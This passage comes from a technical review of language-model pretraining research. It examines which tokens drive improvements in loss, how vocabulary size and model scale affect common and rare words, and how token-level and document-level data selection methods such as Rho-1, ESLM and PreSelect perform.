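where p_small and p_standard are the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct token. G is positive when the model with smaller starting weights did better, and it always lies between −2 and 2. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a doubling gives 0.67 whether the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

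The gap G compresses large differences in loss. If the standard model's loss on a token is x nats higher than the other model's, then G = 2 tanh(x/2). A difference of 0.1 nats gives a gap of 0.10, but a difference of 4 nats gives only 1.93. Here x is the standard model's excess loss relative to the other model, and some data-selection methods use such differences to avoid noisy tokens.

Loss on most tokens changed little or rose slightly, while loss on a minority fell substantially. Hang and colleagues did not report what percentage of tokens were in that minority. To identify what kind of tokens these were, they defined a token's difficulty as the average of the two models' losses on it and sorted the tokens into ten equal bins of about 400 million each. Averaging was sensible because sorting by the standard model's loss alone would have put tokens on which that model happened to do badly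 in the top bin, making the other model look better there by chance.

The gap was largest at moderate to high difficulty and smaller in the hardest bin. Hang and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the hardest bin consists mostly of stray text fragments and unusual symbols that neither model predicts well. Their example of improvement is a short passage that finds the critical point of a quadratic function. The tokens that improved were those for the derivative, the slope, the condition that the gradient is zero, and the resulting point, all of which a reader can infer from the preceding lines.

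The result for the bins is more reliable than the claim about a minority of tokens. Two models with identical settings but different random seeds would also differ on many tokens, and Hang and colleagues did not report how large those differences are. Some of the large individual gains may therefore be due to chance rather than initialization. Chance differences should mostly cancel in an average over 400 million tokens. However, because G compresses large differences, the bin with the highest average gap may not contribute the most to the fall in aggregate loss.

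The evidence for a link to reasoning is mainly that one worked example and benchmark scores. In the adjusted 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 36 billion tokens, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 25.0%. Accuracy rose from 2.7% to 7.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 6% to 10% on the harder MATH500. But the improvement wasn't specific to reasoning, since scores rose by 4.2 points on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and by only 1.3 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

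This supports the claim that much of a fall in loss can come from relatively few tokens, but it counts against the stronger claim that those tokens are the hardest to predict.

### The 2,500 most common words

The strongest evidence against a special role for rare words comes from a study of vocabulary size. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a tokenizer, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new vocabulary entry. Common words become single tokens early, and later merges add increasingly rare ones. Chung and Kim (2025) asked why models still improve when developers enlarge the vocabulary in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*.

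They built vocabularies of about 24,000, 49,000, 98,000 and 196,000 entries and trained a model with each on the same 40 billion characters of educational web text. Every model had 85 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary embeddings. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and measured loss on 5 billion characters of separate text. Since a small vocabulary splits some words that a large one keeps whole, they compared losses on whole words, adding up the losses on the pieces of each split word.

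They called the 2,500 most common words frequent. These words made up 74.4% of the training text, and the smallest vocabulary already stored over 95% of them as single tokens. Enlarging the vocabulary therefore barely changed how they were tokenized, yet it was their loss that fell. The table gives the average loss in nats with the smallest and largest vocabularies.

| Model | 2,500 most frequent words | 20,000 rarest words | Overall |
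|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 4.074 → 3.977 | 11.183 → 13.399 | 3.179 → 3.136 |
| 85 million parameters, more text | 3.845 → 3.742 | 10.199 → 11.787 | 2.991 → 2.941 |
| 450 million parameters | 3.770 → 3.675 | 9.694 → 12.762 | 2.989 → 2.888 |

Loss on rare words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 14 in a million to about 1.5 in a million. Small gains on common words outweighed this deterioration because rare words occur so seldom. A second, noisier corpus, OpenWebText, showed the same pattern.

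Chung and Kim argued that these gains carry over to benchmarks because benchmarks mostly use the same frequent words. The 2,500 frequent words made up 76% to 78% of the tokens in the question-answering benchmarks ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and SciQ, and about 72% in PIQA. On a sample of general web text, the largest vocabulary lowered the loss on the frequent words by about 0.11 nats and the overall loss by about 0.07. Average accuracy on the four benchmarks also rose with vocabulary size. The 24,000-entry model scored 54.73% and the 49,000-entry model 55.44%.

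The larger vocabulary also added parameters, since a model stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for every entry. The 24,000-entry model had 122 million parameters and the 49,000-entry model had 161 million. To check whether the extra parameters explained the gain, Chung and Kim made the second network narrower, which reduced its total to 124 million. Its accuracy fell to 50.68% and its loss rose to 3.563, well above the smaller-vocabulary model's 3.179, though the two models were now nearly the same size. Chung and Kim concluded that enlarging the embeddings contributes little by itself. But narrowing a network also weakens it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

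The overlap of common words is also a weak explanation for the benchmark gains, because any English text consists mostly of common words, including the parts of a question that have no bearing on its answer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It examined 85 models that shared a 24-layer design and were trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and compared each model's benchmark scores with its loss per byte on the questions and reference answers. Loss and score were only weakly correlated, at −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming benchmarks, and +0.02 on a test of grammar. Noise in the scores probably weakened the correlations somewhat, but the least noisy benchmark had the weakest one.

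On multiple-choice questions, the loss on the correct answer, such as "breathing mask", has two parts. The first comes from probability the model gives to phrases that aren't among the options, and the second from probability it gives to the wrong options. Only the second part affects accuracy when the model must choose among the options. Across 49 trained models, most of the difference in loss between tokenizers was in the first part. A new tokenizer can therefore lower the loss on common words without making the model much better at choosing between answers.

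Even loss per byte favors some tokenizers over others. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that untrained models get different values with different tokenizers, because a vocabulary built from real text already makes common strings more probable. Some of the gain in a comparison like Chung and Kim's may therefore come from the tokenizer rather than from anything the network learned.

Still, the frequency result rules out the version of the hypothesis in which "hard tokens" means rare vocabulary items. A model can get much worse at predicting these while getting better overall and slightly better on benchmarks.

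### What larger models improve on

Chung and Kim also compared models of different sizes with the same tokenizer, which avoids the neutrality problem. They concluded that scaling up a model has the same effect as enlarging its vocabulary. In the Pythia family, average loss on the 2,500 frequent words fell from 4.48 nats with 160 million parameters to 3.76 with 1 billion and 3.38 with 6.9 billion.

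Their own figures suggest a broader improvement. They reported each model's overall loss and the share of it that came from the frequent words. For OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, the frequent words contributed 71% of 2.35 nats, or about 1.67 nats. With 7 billion parameters, they contributed 72.5% of 2.12 nats, or about 1.54. The frequent words thus account for 0.13 of the total fall of 0.23 nats, and all other words for the remaining 0.10. The same calculation for other pairs of models gives the following:

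| Comparison | Fall in overall loss | From the 2,500 frequent words | From all other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, 24,000 to 196,000 entries (85 million parameters, more text) | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion to 7 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia, 160 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.81 | 0.32 | 1.49 |

With a larger vocabulary, the frequent words account for more than the whole gain, and the other words cancel part of it. With a larger OLMo-2 model, both groups improve, and the loss from the other words falls by 14%, compared with 8% for the frequent words. In the smallest Pythia comparison, most of the fall comes from outside the frequent words. (Between the 1-billion and 6.9-billion Pythia models, the shares barely changed, so both groups improved in about the same proportion.)

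Words of middling frequency probably account for any improvement that the most common and the rarest words don't explain. Chung and Kim ran a separate comparison with a list of 333,333 English words, counting the 10,000 least frequent as "rare". When OLMo-2 grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, its loss on the rare words fell only from 4.27 to 4.19, while its loss on the 2,500 most common words fell from 2.60 to 2.20. Hundreds of thousands of words on the list lie between these two groups.

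An earlier paper, *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024), found a similar pattern while studying why larger models are worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. It divided the words in stories, newspaper editorials and other texts into fifths by frequency, and compared models from four families. The larger models' advantage in predicting the words themselves was greatest for the least frequent fifth.

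The least frequent fifth of running text is very different from the least frequent fifth of the vocabulary, so the apparent conflict with Chung and Kim's finding may not be a real one. If the 2,500 most common words cover three quarters of a text, its least frequent fifth consists mostly of slightly less common words, including ordinary nouns, adjectives and names. Words that may appear only a few times in billions make up a small part of it.

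Oh and colleagues also tested how the larger models predicted these words by cutting the preceding text to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Losses rose more for larger models than for smaller ones, so the larger models had been making more use of distant context. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, a 2026 study of how models process metaphor, likewise found that a word's loss becomes less closely tied to its frequency as models grow.

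### Common words in difficult contexts

The vocabulary study counts words, while the initialization study counts tokens in context. A frequent word can be easy to predict in most places and very hard in a few. For example, "zero" is easy to predict after "absolute", but in a derivation it may be the result of several lines of algebra.

Suppose "zero" appears 1,000 times in a test corpus. Both models have a loss of 0.5 nats on 950 of those occurrences. On the other 50, the worse model has a loss of 4 nats and the better model has a loss of 1. The average loss on the word is therefore 0.675 nats for the worse model and 0.525 for the better one. Chung and Kim's method would classify this as an improvement on a frequent word, and Hang and colleagues' method would classify it as an improvement on 50 difficult tokens out of 1,000. Both descriptions are correct, because the word is frequent but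 the models differ in only 5% of its contexts.

Some frequent words are hard to predict. In the vocabulary study, frequent words made up about three quarters of the text and about three quarters of the total loss, so each occurrence was, on average, about as hard to predict as an occurrence of any other word. Many of the words an argument depends on, such as "not", "more", "less" and "he", are among the most common in the language.

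This would make the two results compatible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The studies changed different things, and a larger vocabulary may well lower the loss on common words slightly in every context. To find out, one could sort the occurrences of the vocabulary study's frequent words by difficulty and see whether the gain is concentrated in a few contexts or spread over all of them.

For now, both studies are consistent with a version of the hypothesis based on how hard tokens are to predict in context, provided that it excludes the hardest tokens. Selecting tokens by word frequency would miss most of the ones this version covers. Frequency did predict when a model learns a token in the checkpoint studies, but that is a different question from where two finished models differ.

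### The rank of the correct token

A model's loss can fall because it ranks the correct token higher than before, or only because it gives more probability to a correct token it already ranked first. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* separates these two effects. It defines the rank-based error as the number of tokens to which the model gives a higher probability than the correct one, so the error is 0 when the correct token ranks first.

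To split the aggregate loss, group the tokens in a corpus by this error, e. Let p_e be the share of tokens in each group, and Q_e the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens in the group. Let C be the sum of all the Q_e, and let q_e = Q_e/C. Then

L = −Σ p_e ln p_e + Σ p_e ln(p_e/q_e) − ln C.

The first term, called error-entropy, measures how spread out the ranks are. The second, self-alignment, measures how far the pattern of probabilities differs from the pattern of ranks. The third contains ln C, which is called confidence, and higher confidence lowers the loss.

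Suppose a model predicts ten tokens. It ranks the correct token first in seven cases, each time with probability 0.6, second in two cases with probability 0.2, and third in one case with probability 0.05. The average loss is 0.98 nats, made up of 0.802 from error-entropy, 0.015 from self-alignment and 0.163 from the confidence term. If a better model moves one of the second-ranked tokens into first place, error-entropy falls to 0.64. If it instead raises the seven probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 without changing any ranks, the loss falls by 0.20 nats but error-entropy stays at 0.802.

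The researchers applied this to 32 models from several families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, and tested how well a power law in model size fitted each component. The table gives R², the share of variation the fit explains, for all the models together.

| Corpus | Whole loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
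| C4 (web text) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Error-entropy is the only component with a clean trend across model families, and its trend is only slightly cleaner than that of the whole loss. Within single families, other components sometimes followed a power law closely, as self-alignment did in the Qwen models on Wikipedia (0.94) and confidence did in the GPT-2 models on C4 (0.94). The pooled fits mix models with different tokenizers and training data, which could obscure a trend in the smaller components.

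Error-entropy made up roughly 80% to 90% of the loss in small models and less in larger ones. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* uses this declining share to explain why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts. Irreducible loss is a simpler explanation for at least part of the slowdown, since it stays constant and so makes up more of the total as the rest of the loss shrinks.

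The decomposition only partly shows which tokens improve. A token that both models rank first contributes nothing to a change in error-entropy, so the clean part of the trend must come from tokens that at least one of the models ranked lower. That excludes many of the easiest tokens but leaves more than a small minority. In the guessing experiment of Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-3's first choice was wrong 44% of the time. Error-entropy is calculated for a whole corpus, so it can't show whether a few of those tokens moved far up the ranking or many moved up one place.

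A companion study, *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), measured how often 24 models ranked the correct token among their top k choices. If R is that fraction, −ln R fell as a power of model size, with an excellent fit for values of k from 1 to 100. The exponent was below 0.1 for k = 1 and close to 0.2 for k = 100. By this measure, larger models improved faster at placing the correct token in the top hundred than at ranking it first.

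The trend did not hold when k was 20,000 or 30,000, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. At these values, a token counted as a failure only if the model ranked it below tens of thousands of alternatives. Such failures did not become steadily rarer as models grew, and in the GPT-2 family they sometimes became more common. Yue and colleagues suspected random noise, much as Hang and colleagues did for the tokens in their hardest bin.

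## Training on data selected by difficulty

Comparing finished models shows where their losses differ, but not which tokens they learned from. To test whether rare, hard-to-predict tokens drive learning, researchers have to change what a model trains on and see whether it still learns as much. Some have masked the loss on individual tokens, so the model still sees those tokens in the text but isn't trained to predict them. Others have removed whole documents.

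### Rho-1 and excess loss

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known token-level method in *RHO-1*. They first tracked individual tokens through ordinary training, using TinyLlama, a pretrained open model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained it on another 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. After each billion tokens, they measured its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each validation token's losses and sorted the tokens into four groups.

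| Group | Share of tokens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed easy | 51% | Changed by at most 0.2 nats and ended at or below the average loss |
| Fell | 26% | Fell by more than 0.2 nats |
| Rose | 12% | Rose by more than 0.2 nats |
| Stayed hard | 11% | Changed by at most 0.2 nats and ended above the average loss |

The 51% is probably this high because TinyLlama could already predict most ordinary text. Lin and colleagues attributed the 11% mainly to randomness in the text, but a token only needs a steady, above-average loss to be in this group, so some may be only moderately difficult. The loss on many tokens in the two steady groups also fluctuated between checkpoints. Most of the tokens whose loss fluctuated strongly came from chaotic text, such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references.

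Lin and colleagues concluded that ordinary training spends much of its effort on tokens that the model has already learned or cannot learn. To skip both kinds, they used a token's excess loss:

Δ(x) = L_θ(x) − L_ref(x),

where L_θ is the loss of the model in training and L_ref is the loss of a reference model. The reference model's loss serves as an estimate of how predictable the token can become. The method has four steps:

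1. Train a reference model on a small, high-quality corpus.
2. Run it over the main corpus and record its loss on every token.
3. For each batch of training text, compute the current model's loss on every token, subtract the recorded loss, and rank the tokens by the difference.
4. Average the current model's loss over the top k% of tokens only, and use that average to update the model.

The model still receives every token as input. The selection changes during training because excess loss depends on the current model. Mindermann and colleagues had used the same difference in loss in 2022 to select whole examples, but they trained their reference model on a random sample of data instead of a curated one.

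Suppose a page on a mathematics forum contains these four tokens, and k is 50%. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss | Used as a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" after "the square root" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | No |
| Three random digits in a username | 6.90 | 6.90 | 0.00 | No |
| "derivative" at the start of a solution | 2.60 | 1.70 | 0.90 | Yes |
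| "zero" at the end of the solution | 3.10 | 0.80 | 2.30 | Yes |

Both "of" and the digits have an excess loss near zero, because the current model already predicts "of" as well as it can and no model can learn to predict the digits. Ranking tokens by loss alone would have put the digits first.

Lin and colleagues set k to 60% for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral 7B, a larger open model, so both models trained on most of the tokens. If the training text had the same mix of tokens as the validation text, the 26% whose loss fell would make up less than half of TinyLlama's targets. Tokens that stayed easy would account for at least 11 of the 60 percentage points, because the other three groups add up to only 49%.

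For mathematics, they continued the pretraining of both models on OpenWebMath and compared the results with those of ordinary training on the same text. Each model processed about 15 billion tokens, of which 9 billion were targets for TinyLlama and 10.5 billion for Mistral.

| Model and test | All tokens as targets | Selected tokens as targets |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, average of nine tests | 21.6% | 38.1% |
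| TinyLlama, GSM8K | 6.4% | 29.8% |
| TinyLlama, MATH (competition problems) | 2.4% | 14.0% |
| Mistral 7B, average of nine tests | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 42.9% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH (competition problems) | 22.2% | 31.0% |

The gains on general text were smaller. Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, with a reference model trained mostly on collections of instructions and answers. Selection improved the average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8%, with the largest gains, over 10%, in code and mathematics.

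### What the curated text contributes

These effects are large, but only the model trained on selected tokens benefited from a separate set of curated text. The mathematical reference model started from the same base model and made three passes over this text, which was 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematics, some of it written by GPT models. Choosing tokens that resembled the curated text passed some of what the reference model had learned on to the main model. Lin and colleagues found that most of the selected tokens were closely related to mathematics, so the method may work partly by favoring tokens on the right subject.

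They also trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself, without curated text. Instead of excess loss, they used the reference model's own loss and entropy, and masked the tokens where these were highest. The best setting kept 60% of the tokens and raised TinyLlama's average over six tests from 21.5% to 24.8%, a gain of 3.3 points. The model guided by curated text averaged 44.1% on the same tests, a gain of 22.6 points. The change of scoring rule may explain part of the difference between the two gains.

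This version removed the hardest tokens and still did slightly better than ordinary training, which is evidence against the idea that the hardest tokens teach the most. But when Lin and colleagues masked the half of the tokens with the highest loss, the average fell to 20.7%, below the average for ordinary training.

Two other results suggest that the main comparison overstates what token selection adds. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 69,000 worked solutions that used computer tools, selection's advantage shrank to 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for Mistral, though the tests were somewhat different. When they used a TinyLlama reference model to guide the training of Llama 2 7B, the average over nine mathematics tests rose only from 43.5% to 44.4%.

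During mathematical training, the loss on the tokens that the method left out rose significantly. Lin and colleagues observed no harm from this, but they suggested adding an ordinary loss on general text and code to keep the model from specializing too much. They did not test the method on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and they thought that very large models might learn to focus on useful text without it.

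### The screening problem

One objection to training only on the tokens with the highest loss is that useful tokens may be a small minority of hard ones. If so, even a selector that is usually right will keep many useless tokens, for the same reason that most positive results in screening for a rare disease can be false alarms.

Suppose a corpus has a million hard tokens, and a selector keeps 90% of the useful ones and rejects 90% of the useless ones. The fraction of selected tokens that are useful then depends on how many of the million were useful.

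| Useful share of hard tokens | Useful tokens kept | Garbage tokens kept | Useful share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270,000 | 70,000 | 79% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 95,000 | 32% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |

In general, if p is the useful share before selection, t the fraction of useful tokens that the selector keeps and f the fraction of garbage that it keeps, the useful share afterwards is

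pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When few tokens are useful, discarding more of the garbage helps much more than keeping more of the useful tokens. If 5% of tokens are useful, keeping all of them would raise their share of the selected data only from 32% to 34%, while keeping 1% of the garbage instead of 10% would raise it to 83%. The selector also discards a tenth of the useful tokens, which may be hard to replace if they are rare.

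How serious the objection is depends on what counts as useful. If a useful token is one whose loss can fall with training, p may be fairly high. In Lin and colleagues' validation text, tokens whose loss fell outnumbered those that stayed hard by more than two to one. If a useful token is one that teaches a model to reason, p is probably far lower, since many tokens become easier when a model memorizes a name or gets used to a website's layout. Selecting by excess loss lowers f by removing random strings, but it can't separate memorized names from steps in a proof unless the curated text favours one over the other.

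### ESLM

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, proposed a method that needs no reference model. It scores tokens with the current model, by loss in one version and entropy in the other, and keeps those above a threshold that they call the value-at-risk, a term from finance:

VaR_α(S) = the smallest τ such that P(S > τ) ≤ 1 − α,

where S is the score of a token drawn from the batch. In other words, the method discards the lowest-scoring fraction α and trains on the rest. In the version that uses loss, the training objective is then the average loss of the remaining tokens, known as the conditional value-at-risk.

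Bal and colleagues describe the remaining tokens as high-risk, but they chose α from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With α at 0.1 and ten tokens in a batch, the method would mask the easiest token and train on the other nine. It therefore tests whether a model can do without its easiest targets, and provides little evidence about whether a model can learn from a few hard ones.

ESLM first applies the same kind of threshold to whole sequences of 1,024 tokens. It runs each sequence through only the first few layers of the model, averages the token scores, and drops the lowest-scoring sequences before the full model processes the rest. When α is 0.1 in both stages, about 81% of the tokens remain as targets.

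Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on a 6-billion-token mixture of web pages, books, code and other text. They compared how many arithmetic operations each method needed to bring the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, to the same validation loss.

| Method | Computation relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Full ESLM, scoring by loss | −16% |
| ESLM, selecting sequences only | −15% |
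| ESLM, masking tokens only | −2% |
| Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of tokens by a fixed score | −2% |
| Rho-1 | +12% |
| Random selection | +298% |

Selecting whole sequences recovered nearly all the gain. One reason is that dropping a sequence saves all the full model's computation on it, whereas the model still has to process masked tokens. The easiest tokens also contribute little to the loss, so masking them barely changes what the model learns. The result fits the learning-time experiment by Wang and colleagues, who sped up training by reweighting whole samples.

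Strangely, random selection needed four times as much computation as ordinary training. A random subset of tokens gives the same average update as the full batch, only with more noise, so random selection should have needed less than that if it dropped about as many tokens as ESLM did. This is a reason to be cautious about differences of a few percent in the same comparison.

Rho-1's poor result does not contradict the large gains that Lin and colleagues reported, because the two groups tested different things.

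| | Lin and colleagues' main runs | Rho-1 in Bal and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A pretrained model | An untrained model |
| Reference model | Trained further on curated text | An ordinary model trained on the same mixture |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on benchmarks | Loss on held-out text from the mixture |
| Measure of cost | Number of training tokens | Arithmetic operations, including the reference model's |

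Bal and colleagues used an ordinary reference model because a high-quality one is expensive to train. Such a model may identify learnable tokens, but it wasn't trained on better text, so it can't guide selection toward such text. Their measure, average loss on mixed text, also penalizes specialization. If a model gets better at mathematics but worse at predicting forum chatter, its average loss may rise even though it scores higher on mathematics tests.

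ESLM's advantage is modest. It saves arithmetic operations but takes longer than ordinary training, because current hardware handles irregular selections inefficiently. The small model reached the target loss in 5.3 hours with ordinary training, 9.9 hours with loss-based ESLM, 11.7 hours with entropy-based ESLM, and 17.9 hours with Rho-1. Differences in accuracy were also small. With the same amount of computation, the 124-million-parameter models averaged 39.4% with loss-based ESLM and 38.5% with ordinary training. Among the 774-million-parameter models trained on the same mixture, Rho-1 had the highest average, at 44.0%, and ordinary training matched both versions of ESLM or beat them by a fraction of a point.

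Bal and colleagues also replaced 5% of the target tokens with random ones, and ESLM still saved computation, but only 5.4%. A random target nearly always has a high loss, so a rule that drops only the lowest-loss tokens will keep it. An entropy-based rule is no better at rejecting it, because the entropy of the model's prediction doesn't depend on which token comes next.

Another way to avoid a separate reference model is to compare the current model with an older copy of itself. *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model on examples of instructions and good responses. It favours tokens whose loss is lower in the current model than in the older copy, on the grounds that such tokens are neither pure noise nor learned long ago. At the start the two copies are identical, so the selection is nearly random. The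 method also favours tokens that draw heavily on the instruction, as measured by the model's attention weights, because a token that the loss comparison would pass over may still help to predict what follows. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the combined method beat fine-tuning on all response tokens by up to 4.3%. Fine-tuning data are much cleaner than web text, so this result is weak evidence about selecting tokens during pretraining.

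### Keeping hard or easy documents

Researchers selected whole examples by difficulty before they selected individual tokens. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* that whether to keep the hard examples or the easy ones depends on how much data there is. They analysed a simple classifier that has to find the boundary between two categories. Easy examples lie far from the boundary and show roughly where it is, while hard examples lie close to it and help to fix its exact position. A classifier with little data needs the easy examples first, but one with plenty of data can already locate the boundary roughly, so it gains most from the hard ones. Experiments with image classifiers showed a similar pattern.

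That analysis assumed correct labels, so a hard example was always informative. On the web, a hard document may be a difficult proof or a garbled table. Later studies ranked documents by perplexity, the exponential of average loss, which gives the same order as ranking by average loss. Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023), in *When Less Is More*, got their best results from the middle of the ranking, where training on as little as 30% of the data could do better than training on all of it. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, found that the best choice depended on the corpus. High-perplexity documents worked best for the Pile, which has many curated sources, and medium-perplexity documents worked best for Dolma, which is mostly web pages.

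There is also evidence for keeping the easiest documents. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a filter that keeps low-perplexity web documents as one of the baselines for its own method. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 29.1% on seven tests after training on the filtered documents, compared with 28.1% after training on a random sample of the same size.

Keeping documents of high, medium or low perplexity has helped, depending on the corpus. This is probably because documents have high loss for different reasons in clean and noisy corpora. The hardest documents in a curated collection may be technical, while many of the hardest in a web crawl are broken.

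### Documents that distinguish good models from bad ones

Shum and colleagues' own method, PreSelect, replaces difficulty with a comparison between models. They took six models from the Llama family, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and ordered them from worst to best by their average score on 12 benchmarks. For each document, they then calculated what they call its predictive strength:

S = (number of pairs i < j with C_i > C_j) / (N(N − 1)/2),

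where C_i is the loss per character of model i on the document and N is the number of models. S is the fraction of model pairs in which the better model also has the lower loss. With six models there are 15 pairs, so a document that gets one pair wrong scores 14/15, or 0.93. A page of random characters should score about 0.5, because chance decides which model does better on it. A page that every model predicts almost perfectly should score about the same. Like excess loss, the score can therefore pass over both easy and hopeless text, and it needs no curated corpus, although it does depend on the choice of benchmarks.

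Scoring every document this way would take too much computation, so Shum and colleagues scored only 900,000 documents from 3,000 websites. They trained a simple word-based classifier to distinguish about 200,000 of the highest-scoring documents from about 200,000 of the lowest-scoring. They then used the classifier to select 10% of a much larger pool. The table shows the results for models with 1 billion parameters.

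| Training data | Tokens | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 30 billion | 28.1% |
| Low-perplexity documents | 30 billion | 29.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational text) | 30 billion | 31.1% |
| DCLM (text resembling instruction data) | 30 billion | 31.2% |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 33.4% |
| Unselected text | 300 billion | 31.3% |

Models trained on text selected by PreSelect did better than models trained on ten times as much unselected text. They also beat models trained on a random sample, by 2.8 points at 400 million parameters and 4.8 points at 3 billion. This is some of the strongest evidence that a small part of a corpus can teach a model as much as the whole, at least for models of these sizes and a single pass over the data.

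The selected text did not contain an unusual amount of reasoning. Wikipedia's share rose from 0.36% of a random sample to 3.12% of the selected text, and the next three largest sources were websites for fan fiction and erotic stories. PreSelect strongly penalized documents containing words such as "Register", "Shipping" and "Product". Much of the gain may come from replacing shop pages and menus with connected prose. The models were too weak to solve school mathematics or programming problems, so Shum and colleagues measured their loss on text from those subjects instead. On mathematical text, PreSelect lowered the loss from 1.023 to 0.830 bits per character.

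The results depended heavily on the choice of models. In early trials with models from several families, the selected data did no better than a random sample. Shum and colleagues attributed this to noisy benchmark scores, since a prompt that suits one family may not suit another.

### When no filter is best

Selecting a tenth of a pool makes sense if a developer doesn't have enough compute to train on all of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) considered the opposite case, where data is limited but compute is not. For each set of documents, they increased the model size and the number of training steps, repeating the data as needed, and compared the lowest losses they could reach.

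The main experiment used a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Limited repetition | 45.3% |
| English text | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three filters and others like them) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

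None of these filters selects text by difficulty, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about hard tokens. It tests what happens when a model trains on text that most developers consider worthless.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the five filtered versions of the text than with the unfiltered text, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. As computation increased, the unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best. Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text, so the unfiltered text did not benefit from resembling the test data.

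DCLM-Baseline kept only about 14 million tokens, so it might have done worse than the unfiltered text because it was too small. Mohri and colleagues therefore tried 100 million tokens of it, more than RefinedWeb had kept, and it still did worse.

They then added artificial junk to the original sample. In one version, they added web documents with the word order scrambled, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. This hurt the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better with every amount except the largest than with the original sample alone. Scrambled text still carries some information, since "France" and "Paris" tend to appear in the same document. In another version, they added strings of made-up words, which also hurt small models but hurt larger ones less.

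Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks, each with its own kind of input. The model can represent at most r independent patterns. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + noise.

A model with a small r can't learn every pattern, so junk can crowd out useful text. Once r is large enough for every pattern, the junk takes up its own part of the model and does no harm. Real language models are far more complicated, but the experiments fit this account. This account weakens the screening objection for large models, because junk among the targets then wastes computation more than it damages what the model learns.

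False statements are different, because a model can't keep "The capital of France is Copenhagen" apart from true sentences about France. Suppose that a fraction P of the relevant text gives the right answer, and that a filter keeps a fraction t of the right text and f of the wrong text. In a second simple model by Mohri and colleagues, the filter lowers the loss on the right answer by

−ln(P + (1 − P)f/t).

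With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.59 nats if half of the text is right, but by only 0.05 if 95% is right. A filter that keeps a larger share of the wrong text than of the right text raises the loss. Using a language model as a judge, Mohri and colleagues estimated that web documents supporting the correct answers to exam questions in four subjects outnumbered those contradicting them by more than ten to one, so there was little for a filter to correct. Filters that remove a dangerous topic are instead meant to make the model do worse on that topic.

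Whether training on unfiltered text beats training on RefinedWeb depends mainly on the amount of computation. As the sample grew, a model with 1 billion parameters needed more passes over the unfiltered text to beat one trained on RefinedWeb: about one pass for 670 million tokens, three for 2 billion and ten for 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from models of up to 7 billion parameters to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in their source dataset, and estimated that unfiltered training would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, and the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text. They tested only standard dense models, without later training stages.

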